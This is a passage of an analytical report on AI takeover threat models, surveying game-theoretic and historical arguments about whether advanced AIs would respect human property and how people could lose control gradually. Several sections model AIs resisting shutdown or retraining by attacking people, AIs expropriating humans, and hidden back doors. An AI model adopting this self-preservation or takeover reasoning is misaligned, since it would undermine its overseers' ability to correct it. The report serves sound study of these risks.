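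- **Failed attacks are expensive.** Trade that an attacker would lose, and allies who would retaliate, both raise the chance of success that it needs before attacking. The speed of progress has no direct effect on this.
- **Developers cannot gain by endangering everyone.** A common rule on speed does most here, and having fewer or less hostile competitors usually helps. Slower progress might give them time to agree on such a rule, but it does not give any of them a reason to follow it alone.
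- **Rivals notice quickly when someone breaks ranks.** A month's delay in detection matters less if little changes in a month, so slower progress clearly helps.
- **Threatened states can stop a dangerous project without starting a war.** This requires time to act, targets they can reach and a shared understanding of what counts as dangerous. Slower progress provides only the time.

Secrecy helps meet some of these conditions but makes others harder to meet. In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, a leader that doesn't know how strong its rivals are is less likely to attack them, while mutual restraint and deterrence both require rivals to see what the others are doing. Letting outsiders check how fast a developer is advancing, without showing them where its systems are vulnerable, would partly solve this problem. Even then, most of the numbers needed to test whether the conditions hold would be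 missing. Researchers can measure the lag between today's developers, but they can only guess the attack and defence times of systems that don't exist yet.

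## Whether AI systems would uphold human property

A stable balance among powerful AI systems would not by itself protect anyone's savings. Hanson argued in 2009 that shared law could protect savings even if AIs did not share human values.

Hanson compared the problem to emigration. Someone forced to leave home would want a new country that paid for their skills, sold good things cheaply and kept theft and violence in check, and would not choose it by its answers to a survey on moral values. A retired person would care less about the market for skills but just as much about theft. Hanson expected relations with robots to change in a similar way. While robots are not vastly more capable than people, people should want them to be skilled, law-abiding trading partners. Later, people will be like the retired emigrant, with little to sell but a lot that could be stolen. If the robots keep the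 peace among themselves with the same law they apply to people, human savings should buy a comfortable, if not central, place in a very rich world.

The argument depends on one law applying to everybody, and this is its weak point. A country that robs its pensioners frightens younger citizens because they will be old one day. AIs will not become human, so they need some other reason to keep humans under the law that protects AIs.

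### Building in obedience

Developers might supply that reason by training AI agents to obey the law, as O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI*. They are concerned with agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts, and could therefore do many things that would be crimes if a person did them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates the central demand that an agent refuse illegal actions even when they would benefit the person or company it works for. The law of agency already assumes that people who act for others must still obey the law themselves, so that an employer cannot profit by having somebody else break it. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want governments to verify that agents obey the law before giving them any official power.

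Obeying the letter of the law may not be enough to protect human property. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions that are harmless when a person does them are damaging when an AI does them at superhuman speed or scale. For example, large numbers of agents might learn to get around rules against market manipulation that were written with human traders in mind. Many laws also depend on what a person intended, which is hard to establish for an AI. In the farmland example at the start of this report, agents that talked owners into signing away their land might break no law.

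A law-following agent also protects property only while the law does. If a legislature voted to cancel pension rights, the agent would help cancel them. The proposal also depends on the training working. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt to superintelligence on its own. It also asks why AI agents should obey the law, a question economists would try to answer by looking at incentives.

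### Why attack pays when AIs have no rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, study relations between people and human-level AIs whose goals conflict with theirs. Under present law, an AI is its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80%, and an AI capable of planning can foresee this and has reason to resist. In the model, each side can attack or ignore the other. Attacking means trying to disempower the other side for good, so switching off or retraining an AI counts as an attack. These are the payoffs, with the AIs' first:

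| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The numbers are schematic and reflect the assumptions that a successful attacker gets resources the loser would have used, that fighting destroys some of those resources, that attacking is better than being attacked, and that war between two attackers destroys the most.

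If people attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring people. Attacking is better for the AIs either way, which makes it their dominant strategy, and the same calculation holds for people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had ignored the other.

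Threatening the AIs with legal penalties does not help, because they already expect to be shut down, but giving them a right not to be deleted might help. Suppose people still make the AIs work for human ends but must treat them less harshly, so that obedient AIs get 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AIs then prefer obeying to fighting, and people prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone. But if the payoff for a one-sided attack is 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement exists, because the AIs would need more than 1,000 to prefer obeying, people would need more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement, and there is only 3,999 to divide.

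### What repeated trade changes

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the rights companies have to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. A sale without enforceable contracts is a small version of the same trap. Each side gets 3 if both trade honestly and 1 if neither performs, but a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5 and leaves the seller with 0. If the seller can sue, each side gets 2 after a default, and honest trade is the best choice for both.

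A contract not to attack would be worthless, since no court would be left to enforce it after one side won a war. Courts can, however, enforce small bargains, such as trading some computing power for a vaccine. These bargains can also be repeated, whereas an attack would end any further trade. If each trade has a payoff of 3, then 1,667 trades yield 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack.

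This calculation leaves out discounting, or valuing later gains less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed, but with their payoffs that is true only for very patient traders. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which is more than 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. A party that trades once a day could discount the future by up to about 20% a year and still prefer peace, but one that trades once a week could discount it by only about 3% a year. Larger gains per trade would allow more discounting, while a modest risk that the relationship will soon end would allow less.

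Peaceful trade also requires that the two sides not know which trade will be their last. If they knew, each would plan to attack at that point, and expecting this of the other, each would attack earlier. AIs that could predict when human work would lose its value might therefore attack people well before that date.

Even endless trade does not make peace the only equilibrium. The new game is a stag hunt, in which cooperating is best only if the other side cooperates too. An AI that trades while people attack still gets nothing. If peaceful trade is worth *V* in total, the AI should trade only if it thinks the chance that people will do the same is above 1,000/(*V* − 4,000). With 1,667 future trades, trade is barely more profitable than attack and this threshold is 99.9%, so peace is fragile. The threshold falls to 50% with 2,000 trades and 20% with 3,000, which makes peace much more stable.

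Salib and Goldstein think law can create the necessary confidence. They would grant the rights early, while people can still force AIs to work for nothing, because giving up that advantage would show the offer is sincere. They also cite evidence that trade discourages violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded have less religious conflict today, and a 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. In all these cases, though, both sides were human and each had something the other would keep needing.

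### Would people keep their promises?

AIs would have to trust people as well. A legislature that grants AIs rights can repeal them, and if AIs expect a repeal, the payoffs revert to those in the first table. Salib and Goldstein make this argument against granting AIs only a right not to be deleted. Honouring that right costs people money, so AIs would expect people to abandon it. People who believed AIs were getting stronger would also have reason to attack while they could still win. Contract rights are more credible because people profit from the trade those rights allow.

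But the people who profit from trade may not be the ones who decide to end it. A company might gain by seizing what its AI had earned, while the public bore the risk of retaliation. A frightened electorate might not weigh the gains from trade against the risks of ending it at all. Salib and Goldstein reassure readers that if some AIs tried to seize power, people would probably unite to override AI rights. That makes the rights safer for people to grant, but it also makes them less valuable to AIs, because an AI that had honoured every contract could lose everything over what a different AI did.

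Governments could also leave AIs' rights in place but tax AIs so heavily that the rights become worthless. Salib and Goldstein reply that foreign companies and immigrants usually cannot vote, yet few governments tax them this heavily, since doing so would destroy the benefits of dealing with them. The comparison is encouraging, but AIs may be unable to take their business elsewhere, as foreign companies usually can, and may have no home government to speak up for them, as immigrants often do.

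### When people have nothing to sell

In this model, peace lasts only while trade with people is worthwhile. Salib and Goldstein think it could remain worthwhile even after AIs are better than people at every job, because of comparative advantage. Their example is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant needs a full hour and charges $300. The lawyer hires the accountant because doing the taxes herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Likewise, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its chips for other work.

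The argument fails if the AI is short of energy, because people need energy to live, and an AI that could do the same work with less would do better to take over the power supply. It also fails if the AI is so strong that it would lose almost nothing by attacking. Salib and Goldstein accept both limits.

People might also have to give up most resources to avoid a war. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each expects to get 40% by fighting and would accept any settlement that gave it more. If the AIs' chance of winning were 95%, they would expect to get 76% by fighting. People could still avoid war by making concessions, but they would keep no more than 24% of all resources. In this model, a settlement depends on what each side could take by force, regardless of who legally owns the property.

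### Property as a point of coordination

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi also wants AIs to own property, but does not assume they will need human workers. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. Assadi thinks people may do no work at all and live off what they own. AIs would respect that property, Assadi argues, because secure property is a focal point, an arrangement that each party keeps to because it expects the others to.

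Assadi asks why the other 49 American states do not take Alaska's wealth, roughly a trillion dollars, and share it out. They could do so by changing the constitution or by fighting a war, which they would easily win. Affection for Alaskans is part of the reason, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that everyone else would worry about losing their own property next. Even owners who felt safe would suffer, because people who were worried would work and invest less. An AI with savings would have the same reason to leave human property alone.

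In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan suggests that AIs could rob only those who produce nothing, which would be a safer rule for them because every working AI would know it was safe. Assadi argues that today's best AI will eventually be useless too, and by then it will be living off its savings. A rule that the useless lose their property would therefore be bad for any AI that expects to be overtaken.

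Filan then imagines top AIs that will never be overtaken and do 60% of the work, while weaker ones do the other 40%. Assadi replies that robbing people might frighten the weaker AIs into something like a general strike, or at least into demanding higher pay. Filan points out that the top AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, an option human conquerors never had. Assadi answers that computers are easier to destroy than land, so threatened AIs could destroy theirs before they were captured. The economy might also continue to need small, cheap models for repetitive jobs, in which case the victors would have to build replacements. Both replies are plausible, but they rest on guesses about how well future data centres will be protected and which jobs will suit small models.

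Assadi adds that if AIs can demand wages, developers will recover their costs only by building AIs that willingly hand over some of what they earn, which gives each company a financial reason to work on alignment. Filan objects that a developer who could do this reliably could presumably make its AIs safe without property rights. Assadi expects early AIs to be easy to align but thinks that values will drift over later generations, so property rights would become the main protection.

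### Why the speed of takeoff and the variety of AIs matter

The argument works only if there are other owners who would see a theft and lose confidence. If one AI quickly outgrew the whole economy, it would not need anyone else's work, and other owners' loss of confidence could not hurt it. Assadi accepts that it could then take everything and that property rights would offer little protection. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software ever faster, at 5–10%.

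Slow progress also gives AIs time to become dependent on human institutions. Assadi stresses that AI abilities are uneven compared with human ones, so a system can excel at competitive programming and still struggle to book a flight. There should therefore be a long period when AIs and people need each other's help, and when AIs earn wages, sign contracts and buy shares under human law. By the time human labour is worthless, the AIs' wealth would depend on the same legal system that records what people own.

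AIs that were exceptionally good at cooperating might agree to recognise only one another's property. If AIs differ widely in this skill, such an agreement would exclude many of them along with the humans, and the excluded AIs would have reason to resist. In the interview, Assadi says that one AI rising slowly or twenty AIs rising very fast would be more dangerous than many AIs rising slowly, but less dangerous than one AI rising fast. On this account, a gradual takeoff and a multipolar world each help protect property, and property is safest with both.

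### The historical cases

Assadi's main example of what happens when a state abolishes property is War Communism. From 1918 to 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and banned private trade. By Assadi's figures, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their people. Assadi acknowledges that the First World War and the civil war caused some of this damage.

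The episode is good evidence that robbing producers ruins production, but weaker evidence about robbing people who live off investments, because they cannot respond by working less. Production would then suffer only if the AIs doing the work became afraid of being robbed too, and whether they would is disputed. Assadi notes that within a few years Lenin gave up on abolishing property. But a state can make property secure again without returning anything to the previous owners, and AIs might do the same.

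The removal of the Cherokees is a harder case for Assadi. President Thomas Jefferson had wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, so that they might need only about a tenth of their land and could give up the rest in what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. The Cherokees adopted modern farming and a government modelled on the American one. White settlers invaded their land anyway, and President Andrew Jackson broke the treaties and expelled them. Assadi argues that this was irrational even on selfish grounds, because other tribes stopped trusting American promises and the wars that followed were costly.

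Taking the Cherokees' land may have been costly, but the cost did not prevent it. The Cherokees had treaties and had adapted to the stronger society's institutions, much as Assadi hopes people and AIs will adapt to each other. The costs that Assadi lists arose in dealings with other tribes. He does not claim that white Americans began to fear for their own farms, yet that kind of fear would have to restrain AIs. Even Jefferson's plan, which Assadi considers economically rational though not just, would have taken most of the land. The case also shows how a stronger party can break its promises once it no longer needs the weaker one's trust. AIs might fear this from people today, and people might fear it from AIs later.

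Assadi regards Tasmania as the clearest case in which taking everything was rational for the conquerors. Rising seas cut the island off about 12,000 years ago, and its small population lost much of its technology over time. When Europeans arrived around 1800, they found no central authority to negotiate with. They killed many Tasmanians in a brief war and sent the survivors to a penal colony, where they gradually died out. Assadi gives two reasons to expect a better outcome with AI. In Tasmania, the gap in ability was enormous, and the two peoples had never shared a system of property.

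Filan points out that the gap between AIs and people will probably become that large eventually. If so, only the shared system would make humanity's position different from the Tasmanians', and the Cherokee case suggests that this protection can fail.

Assadi is right that total expropriation was not the rule. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, and Aztec royals became Spanish nobles because this made Mexico easier to govern. In Assadi's telling, the Mongols planned to kill conquered China's population and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser persuaded them to tax it instead. These conquerors spared people who were useful to them. That supports Salib and Goldstein's argument from trade more than Assadi's claim that people would be safe even if they were useless.

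The best historical evidence that fear spreads from victims to bystanders is in a footnote by Salib and Goldstein, who quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition. The Inquisition confiscated the assets of rich merchants whom it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Creditors could not recover loans to the merchants it imprisoned, so foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general. Robbing one group damaged trade for other merchants too, as Assadi would predict. But society's interest in secure property did not restrain the Inquisition, which used the confiscated money to find more victims, and the king and nobility could do little to stop it.

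### Hens, mice and ice-cream sellers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that bystanders would be alarmed at all. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, they observe that nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that the farmer is a thief. AIs could likewise respect each other's property and ignore ours without contradiction. Two AIs dividing up resources would not need to agree that most of the Earth belongs to humans if humans could offer little resistance.

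They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the big decisions. We can easily predict that the human residents would eventually hold nearly all the power, though nobody can say when or how the arrangement would end.

Their technical argument is that AIs may be able to establish trust in ways people can't. One AI might inspect another's mind to check that it was honest, or redesign itself to be easier to check. Two AIs might jointly build a third that both trusted to represent their interests. People could not join such a deal, because they could neither design a trustworthy mind nor tell a fair design from a fraudulent one. If AIs can check directly whether a partner would rob them, they don't have to guess from how it treated humans. This challenges the central premise of Assadi's argument, that AIs will judge one another by their past behaviour.

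Assadi doubts that inspection will work so well. Neural networks are opaque even to the AIs built from them, so Fearon's two obstacles to bargaining, private information and promises that cannot be trusted, would not disappear. An AI built to enforce a treaty might contain a back door that a less sophisticated party could miss. Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than people, but still imperfectly. Weaker AIs would be in much the same position as people, because they could not check the designs of stronger AIs.

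On animals, Assadi borrows the researcher Katja Grace's point that people don't trade with ants because ants cannot understand an offer. If they could, people might pay them to clean pipes. Humans can understand offers and already have a system of property. Assadi also compares Amazon to someone selling ice cream on a beach. The seller could never understand Amazon's legal structures or software, yet Amazon does not seize the ice cream. But police and courts that Amazon does not control also protect the seller. The example would show much less if AIs ran the courts as well as the companies.

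In the interview, Filan pursues the comparison with animals, arguing that people who worry about how AIs will treat them could set a good example by not eating pigs, but most do not. Assadi replies that few people have thought about setting an example for AI, whereas AIs will know that more capable AIs are coming. Filan answers that even among people who work on AI risk, vegetarians are probably a minority. Knowing that a stronger party may arrive one day does not seem to change behaviour much, at least among humans.

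Assadi also questions whether conflict would set AIs against humans. Most natural divisions do not lead to war, and alliances may be mixed, with people and AIs in one company or country competing against people and AIs in another. AIs that robbed all humans would then be robbing their own allies. Denying AIs any rights could create the division that people fear by giving all AIs a common grievance. Assadi notes that slave revolts have often ended in indiscriminate massacres of free people. Mixed alliances protect their human members while those members contribute something. Once they stop contributing, their AI partners might drop them, and Assadi concedes that the alliances could eventually consist entirely of AIs.

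### Premises still unsettled

The dispute depends on several facts about future AIs that nobody can yet establish, including whether they will be able to verify each other's intentions. If they can do so easily and reliably, Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that AIs could rob people without frightening one another.

Another question is whether AIs will fear becoming obsolete. Filan suggests that designers could make them easy to upgrade, so that an old AI would never have to retire. Assadi replies that people might be upgraded too, but this seems harder, since nobody designed the human brain for it.

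It is also unclear whether AIs could keep a first theft from spreading. Filan imagines that each AI has a 0.5% chance of taking some human property, and that once one does, the others have less reason to hold back. With 200 independent AIs, the chance that at least one would take some is 63%. Assadi hopes that AIs would police one another to protect the system, and blames the United States for failing to police settlers on Cherokee land. A theft would be harder to confine if human and AI wealth were mixed, for example if AIs held mortgages on human land. Separate registers for human and AI owners would make a theft easier to confine.

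When asked, Assadi put the risk of a disaster such as human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5–10% if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the risk that remains even with property rights is that a single AI rises very fast. The estimate is a guess and covers only catastrophes. Assadi expects some people to lose property in future wars and revolutions whatever happens.

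How much people own may matter as much as whether AIs respect ownership. Suppose people hold 90% of all wealth and AIs hold 10%. Ignoring the cost of fighting, AIs as a group would gain by taking everything unless the resulting loss of confidence destroyed more than 90% of all wealth. If people held only 5%, a loss of just over 5% would leave the AIs worse off. The city run by mice resembles the first case, while Assadi expects the second, with AIs eventually owning most property because they earn and invest more.

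On these figures, the most dangerous time is when AIs are strong enough to take what they want but own very little. Gradual progress could shorten or prevent that period by letting AIs build up savings while they are still too weak to take property from others. This would require the law to let AIs own property, which it currently does not.

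## How people could lose control gradually

People could lose control without anyone stealing their property or breaking a law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this could happen through many small decisions to replace people with AI, each sensible for whoever makes it.

People influence institutions openly by voting, choosing what to buy and going to court. They also have influence because institutions depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so both have reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them. If AI does the same work better or more cheaply, institutions lose this reason, and people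 have only their votes, purchases and lawsuits to protect them.

This means people lose some of their power to demand new rules each year, which is a problem for anyone counting on gradual progress to give institutions time. A slow transition therefore mainly helps those who act early in it.

### Economy, state and culture

Most people live on wages, and what they buy largely determines what firms produce. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to outperform people in so many kinds of work at once that displaced workers have no obvious next job. As wages shrink, people control less of the economy's spending, and AI systems make more of the purchasing and investment decisions. Production might then shift towards what AI-run firms buy from one another, such as chips and electricity.

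In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that everyone would lose economic power. People's wages may vanish, but by default humans will still own the machines. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to those owners, who can have capable AIs invest it. Davidson therefore expects extreme inequality among people, with a few still firmly in charge. Everyone would lose economic power only if AIs owned a great deal themselves or managed their owners' money badly.

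Officials and soldiers can refuse orders, so even a dictator has to keep many people loyal. Automated police and administrators would remove that limit. Politicians might still pass laws, with AI systems recommending, drafting and applying them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how people could lose control of the military in a similar way. Refusing to adopt a superior AI system looks irresponsible while rivals are adopting theirs, and once AI runs an operation, the operation may be too complex for people to supervise. The paper suggests that each country should insist on human control of its adversaries' forces, since an unchecked system endangers other countries too.

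Culture has so far spread through human minds, so beliefs that ruined or killed the people who held them tended to die out. That check weakens if AIs produce most of what people read and watch, and if a society can prosper without healthy, productive people. Davidson accepts this but thinks that human audiences will still have the money, that people who fall for harmful content will visibly do badly, and that others will copy those who do well. This argument assumes that audiences already know what they want, but culture partly shapes what they want.

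People may also become attached to AI quickly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and used them as a source of security when their mothers were away.

### How pressure spreads

If only one of these areas went wrong, the others might correct it. Voters could tax AI profits, for example, or customers could boycott a company that had captured the government. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a failure in one area is more likely to spread to the others. Companies that grow rich from AI can pay for lobbying and media, which makes voters less inclined to object. A government that relies on those companies for revenue and administration hesitates to regulate them, which lets them grow richer still.

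Remedies can also move the burden from one area to another. A basic income would keep people fed after their wages disappeared, but they would then depend on the state's goodwill when the state needed them least.

The same links could work in people's favour. Voters with a secure income can pay for independent media and support parties that keep AI companies in check. Feedback between the three areas makes a good or bad start matter more, but it does not determine whether the start is good or bad.

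### Why many developers may make it worse

Competition puts firms at a disadvantage if they keep people involved in work that AI could do alone. Suppose that having people check an AI's decisions adds 10% to a firm's costs. A monopolist can afford this, but in a crowded market where firms make a profit of 5%, a firm that keeps the checks loses money until it drops them or closes. Even if its managers want people to stay in control, only a rule that binds all the firms would change this result.

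*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a similar process among AIs. Some leave a share of resources to people and others keep everything, and those that keep more grow faster. Suppose the considerate AIs leave people 20%. If inspectors catch half of the inconsiderate AIs and confiscate 30% of what those AIs hold, the average penalty is 15%. That is less than the 20% the considerate AIs give up, so the inconsiderate ones spread. If inspectors confiscated 50% instead, the average penalty would be 25% and the inconsiderate AIs would die out. The inspectors must come from outside this population of AIs, or they will catch fewer offenders as offenders become more common.

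Competition among people also weakens their bargaining position. If several groups can supply the same thing, such as labour to maintain data centres, they undercut one another until none gains from the deal. Rival AIs might bid for human help, but none would pay more than that help was worth to it.

Davidson thinks coordination would be fairly easy because a few governments and companies lead the field, they deal with one another repeatedly, and truthful AI advisers would warn them if they were about to lose control. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

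But this reassurance depends on there being few developers. Davidson imagines the most plausible version of the opposite case, with about 20 frontier companies, several rival geopolitical blocs and hundreds of firms adapting models for sale. In this scenario, firms attract users with flattering AIs, and people who distrust such systems use AI less and fall behind. Having many different developers makes it harder for any one of them to take over, but it would also make this gradual loss of control harder to stop.

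### A state that no longer lives off wages

A state can come to need its citizens less if their work provides less of its tax revenue. AI systems are not taxable persons under present law, as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, so a government loses payroll and income tax when one replaces a worker. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), tax makes up about a third of the cost of employing a worker. When an AI agent does the job, the same value becomes profit or capital gains, which governments tax far less.

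A hypothetical country has a national income of 100, of which 60 is wages and 40 is income from capital. It taxes wages at one-third and capital income at 15%. AI then reduces wages to 10 and raises capital income to 90. In the last column, the government has raised the tax on capital income to 25% to make up for the lost revenue.

| | Before AI | After AI, old rates | After AI, higher capital tax |
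|---|---|---|---|
| Tax from wages | 20.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Tax from capital | 6.0 | 13.5 | 22.5 |
| Total revenue | 26.0 | 16.8 | 25.8 |
| Share from wages | 77% | 20% | 13% |

The higher tax solves the budget problem but leaves voters with less leverage. Suppose the government cancels an election and the whole workforce goes on strike for a year. Before AI, most machines stand idle without workers, so the state loses all its tax from wages and, say, three-quarters of its tax from capital, which comes to 24.5 out of 26, or 94% of its revenue. After AI, perhaps only a tenth of capital income still depends on workers, and the same strike costs the state 5.6 out of 25.8, or 22%. A government that cared only about revenue would make huge concessions to end the first strike but could wait out the second.

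Bargaining power shifts to whoever runs the machines. If five companies of equal size earn all the capital income, each pays 17% of the state's revenue, and any two of them can do more damage by withholding taxes than all the workers together.

Voters have the same legal rights in every column, and as long as the government respects elections, they can vote themselves as much of the 90 as they like. But they have lost most of the means they would need to defend the vote if the government stopped respecting it.

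Growth would make it easier for the government to support people, but would not increase its need to do so. If capital income rose to 990, a 15% tax would raise about 149, and the government could pay everyone their old wages with 40% of its total revenue.

### Ownership without power

Citizens who own shares in automated companies may be better protected than citizens who live on benefits, but only if they can enforce their rights as shareholders. To do that, they have to find out what the company is doing, vote on it, sue if the managers ignore the vote, and rely on someone to carry out the court's order. If AI systems keep the accounts, advise judges and staff the police, and few people can check their work, shareholders may keep every legal right and be unable to use any of them. Kulveit and colleagues stress that people could remain the formal owners of an economy they no longer direct.

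British taxes are a mild example of how formal power can be separated from real power. The tax authority still collects them in the King's name, though the King has no say in how the government spends them. This arrangement has lasted a long time, which suggests that the separation can continue indefinitely. But English monarchs lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, so the example does not show that people can lose control without noticing.

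Mohseni's model states when people without real control could still get a good bargain. An AI that doesn't care about people will agree to leave them better off than before AI only if

dependence + cost of conflict > share people need.

Dependence is the fraction of its output that the AI would lose without human help. The cost of conflict is the fraction it would lose if bargaining failed and people fought back. The right-hand side is the fraction of all resources that people need to live as well as they did before AI. If people need 20%, a dependence of 30% is enough to make a bargain that gives them this much possible. If dependence falls to 10% and people can destroy only 5% of output, the total is 15% and no such bargain is possible. Even when one is possible, an AI with a strong bargaining position may be able to give people less than they need.

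Courts and regulators mostly belong in the second term, because they protect people by making it expensive to mistreat them. A $10 billion fine is a tenth of a $100 billion output but only a hundredth of a $1 trillion output, so penalties have to grow with the economy. Mohseni adds that if a law still binds AIs after people have lost all leverage, someone must be enforcing it, and people's safety then depends on whether the enforcer cares about them.

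The model assumes, but does not prove, that AI will need people less as it improves. New kinds of human work might keep appearing, and better technology might reduce the share of resources people need. The conclusion also changes if AI remains a tool without goals of its own, because people would then be bargaining with its owners instead. This is close to Davidson's view.

### The reply from Marx's mistake

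Goldstein and Salib, who proposed contract rights for AIs, argue in *Liberalism Forever* (2026) that the literature on gradual loss of control repeats an error made by Karl Marx. Marx saw real trends in early industrial society, including pressure on wages and the concentration of wealth and power, but he projected them forward to a crisis that liberal societies avoided. Industrial growth eventually raised wages, democracies built welfare states, and the American government broke up Standard Oil. Nobody in the nineteenth century could have foreseen the details of these changes, so our inability to name the remedy for AI does not show that there won't be one.

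Goldstein and Salib expect voters who face starvation to demand redistribution, and those voters would be a majority because AI would threaten most people's jobs. Redistribution would also keep markets serving people, because those who receive the money would remain the main customers. In the example above, a 50% tax on the capital income of 90 would pay for transfers of 45. Together with wages of 10, this would give ordinary people 55% of national income before other taxes, compared with 60% before AI, but more than four-fifths of their income would depend on a political decision.

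Whether the comparison with Marx holds depends on what made the earlier corrections work. Wages rose because employers competed for workers. Goldstein and Salib's example, that the coal miner of one century could be the ultrasound technician of the next, also depends on employers still needing human skills.

The welfare state relied on votes, and Goldstein and Salib explain the spread of voting with a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In this model, the poor threaten revolution and the rich offer them higher transfers. The poor don't believe the offer, because the rich could withdraw it once the unrest died down. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible, since it is hard to take back. The poor have power here because they are dangerous, whether or not anyone needs their labour. (How far actual nineteenth-century reforms fit this pattern is a historical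 question.)

AI could remove this second source of power as well, if machines did the policing. Goldstein and Salib accept that elites would then have no special incentive to share. But they doubt that the threat of revolt will disappear, because new technology might give ordinary citizens powerful weapons, and poor AIs with their own goals might also demand redistribution. Neither possibility is very reassuring, since giving citizens such weapons would make catastrophes easier to cause, and the AIs would be bargaining for themselves.

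Standard Oil is a better comparison. Breaking it up required a government stronger than the company, but did not obviously depend on the government needing the company's workers. A similar breakup would be harder if the firm's systems ran the government's offices.

Democracy may also outlast the conditions that produced it. Pensioners no longer work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Goldstein and Salib use selectorate theory, which explains policy by how many supporters a leader needs to stay in power. A leader who needs half the electorate cannot afford to bribe each supporter, so public services are the cheapest way to win. If one company owned all the AI, a majority could tax it heavily or even seize it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which they wrote with Yonathan Arbel, likewise argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate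 AI.

This is a good reason to expect redistribution while elections are honest, but it doesn't explain what would keep them honest. Today's pensioners live among workers who could strike and soldiers who could refuse to fire on a crowd, and a fully automated country would have neither.

### Would an AI state resemble an oil state?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to give its citizens a voice. Oil states are the usual comparison. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses this comparison to argue that governments should pass a tax on AI use early, before they lose the incentive to look after people. The paper overstates the point by listing Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Both states give their citizens generous benefits but little political power,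 which better illustrates what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

Goldstein and Salib reply that the economist Hazem Beblawi, whose work lies behind the comparison, defined rentier states more narrowly, as states whose income comes mostly from abroad and which need only a few people to help produce it. Typically, the state also owns the oil. A government that taxes privately owned AI still needs the owners to cooperate, and if redistribution lets ordinary people buy shares, the owners will be a large part of the population. Norway has great oil wealth and remains responsive to its voters.

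The definition may fit AI better than this reply suggests. A country whose AI companies sell to the whole world would receive much of its revenue from abroad and need few people to produce it. Norway, a democracy before it found oil, supports the view that good institutions can survive sudden wealth, but most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes.

Owners are also less able than workers to withhold what they contribute. A state cannot use a nurse's skills without the nurse, but it can seize a data centre and keep it running. Goldstein and Salib rely on this when they say that a majority could easily expropriate a single AI company. A government that no longer answered to the majority could also expropriate millions of small shareholders.

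The industrial record therefore supports Goldstein and Salib for the period when AI has displaced many workers but the country still needs the rest. It is weak evidence about a later period when the state needs almost none of its people, because it includes no such state.

### Resistance and differences between countries

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that scenarios of gradual loss of control, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, leave out society's reactions. In these scenarios, feedback only makes things worse and people mostly watch. New technology has often provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke textile machines to the Hollywood writers who struck in 2023, partly over AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may organise better than earlier workers did. Fear of advanced AI might even cause a political upheaval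 before the technology arrives, and redirect its development.

The objection is right that gradual change gives people time to notice and react. But the writers had leverage because studios still needed scripts from them, while the Luddites faced machines that could replace them. Jedlička accepts that the Luddites had little lasting direct effect. Resistance is likely to achieve most while AI still depends on people, and Mohseni concludes that people should set binding terms during that period. Davidson suggests leaving much of the work until the problem is visible, because people will then understand it better and have AI to help. That would be sensible only if people still had the power to act on what they learned.

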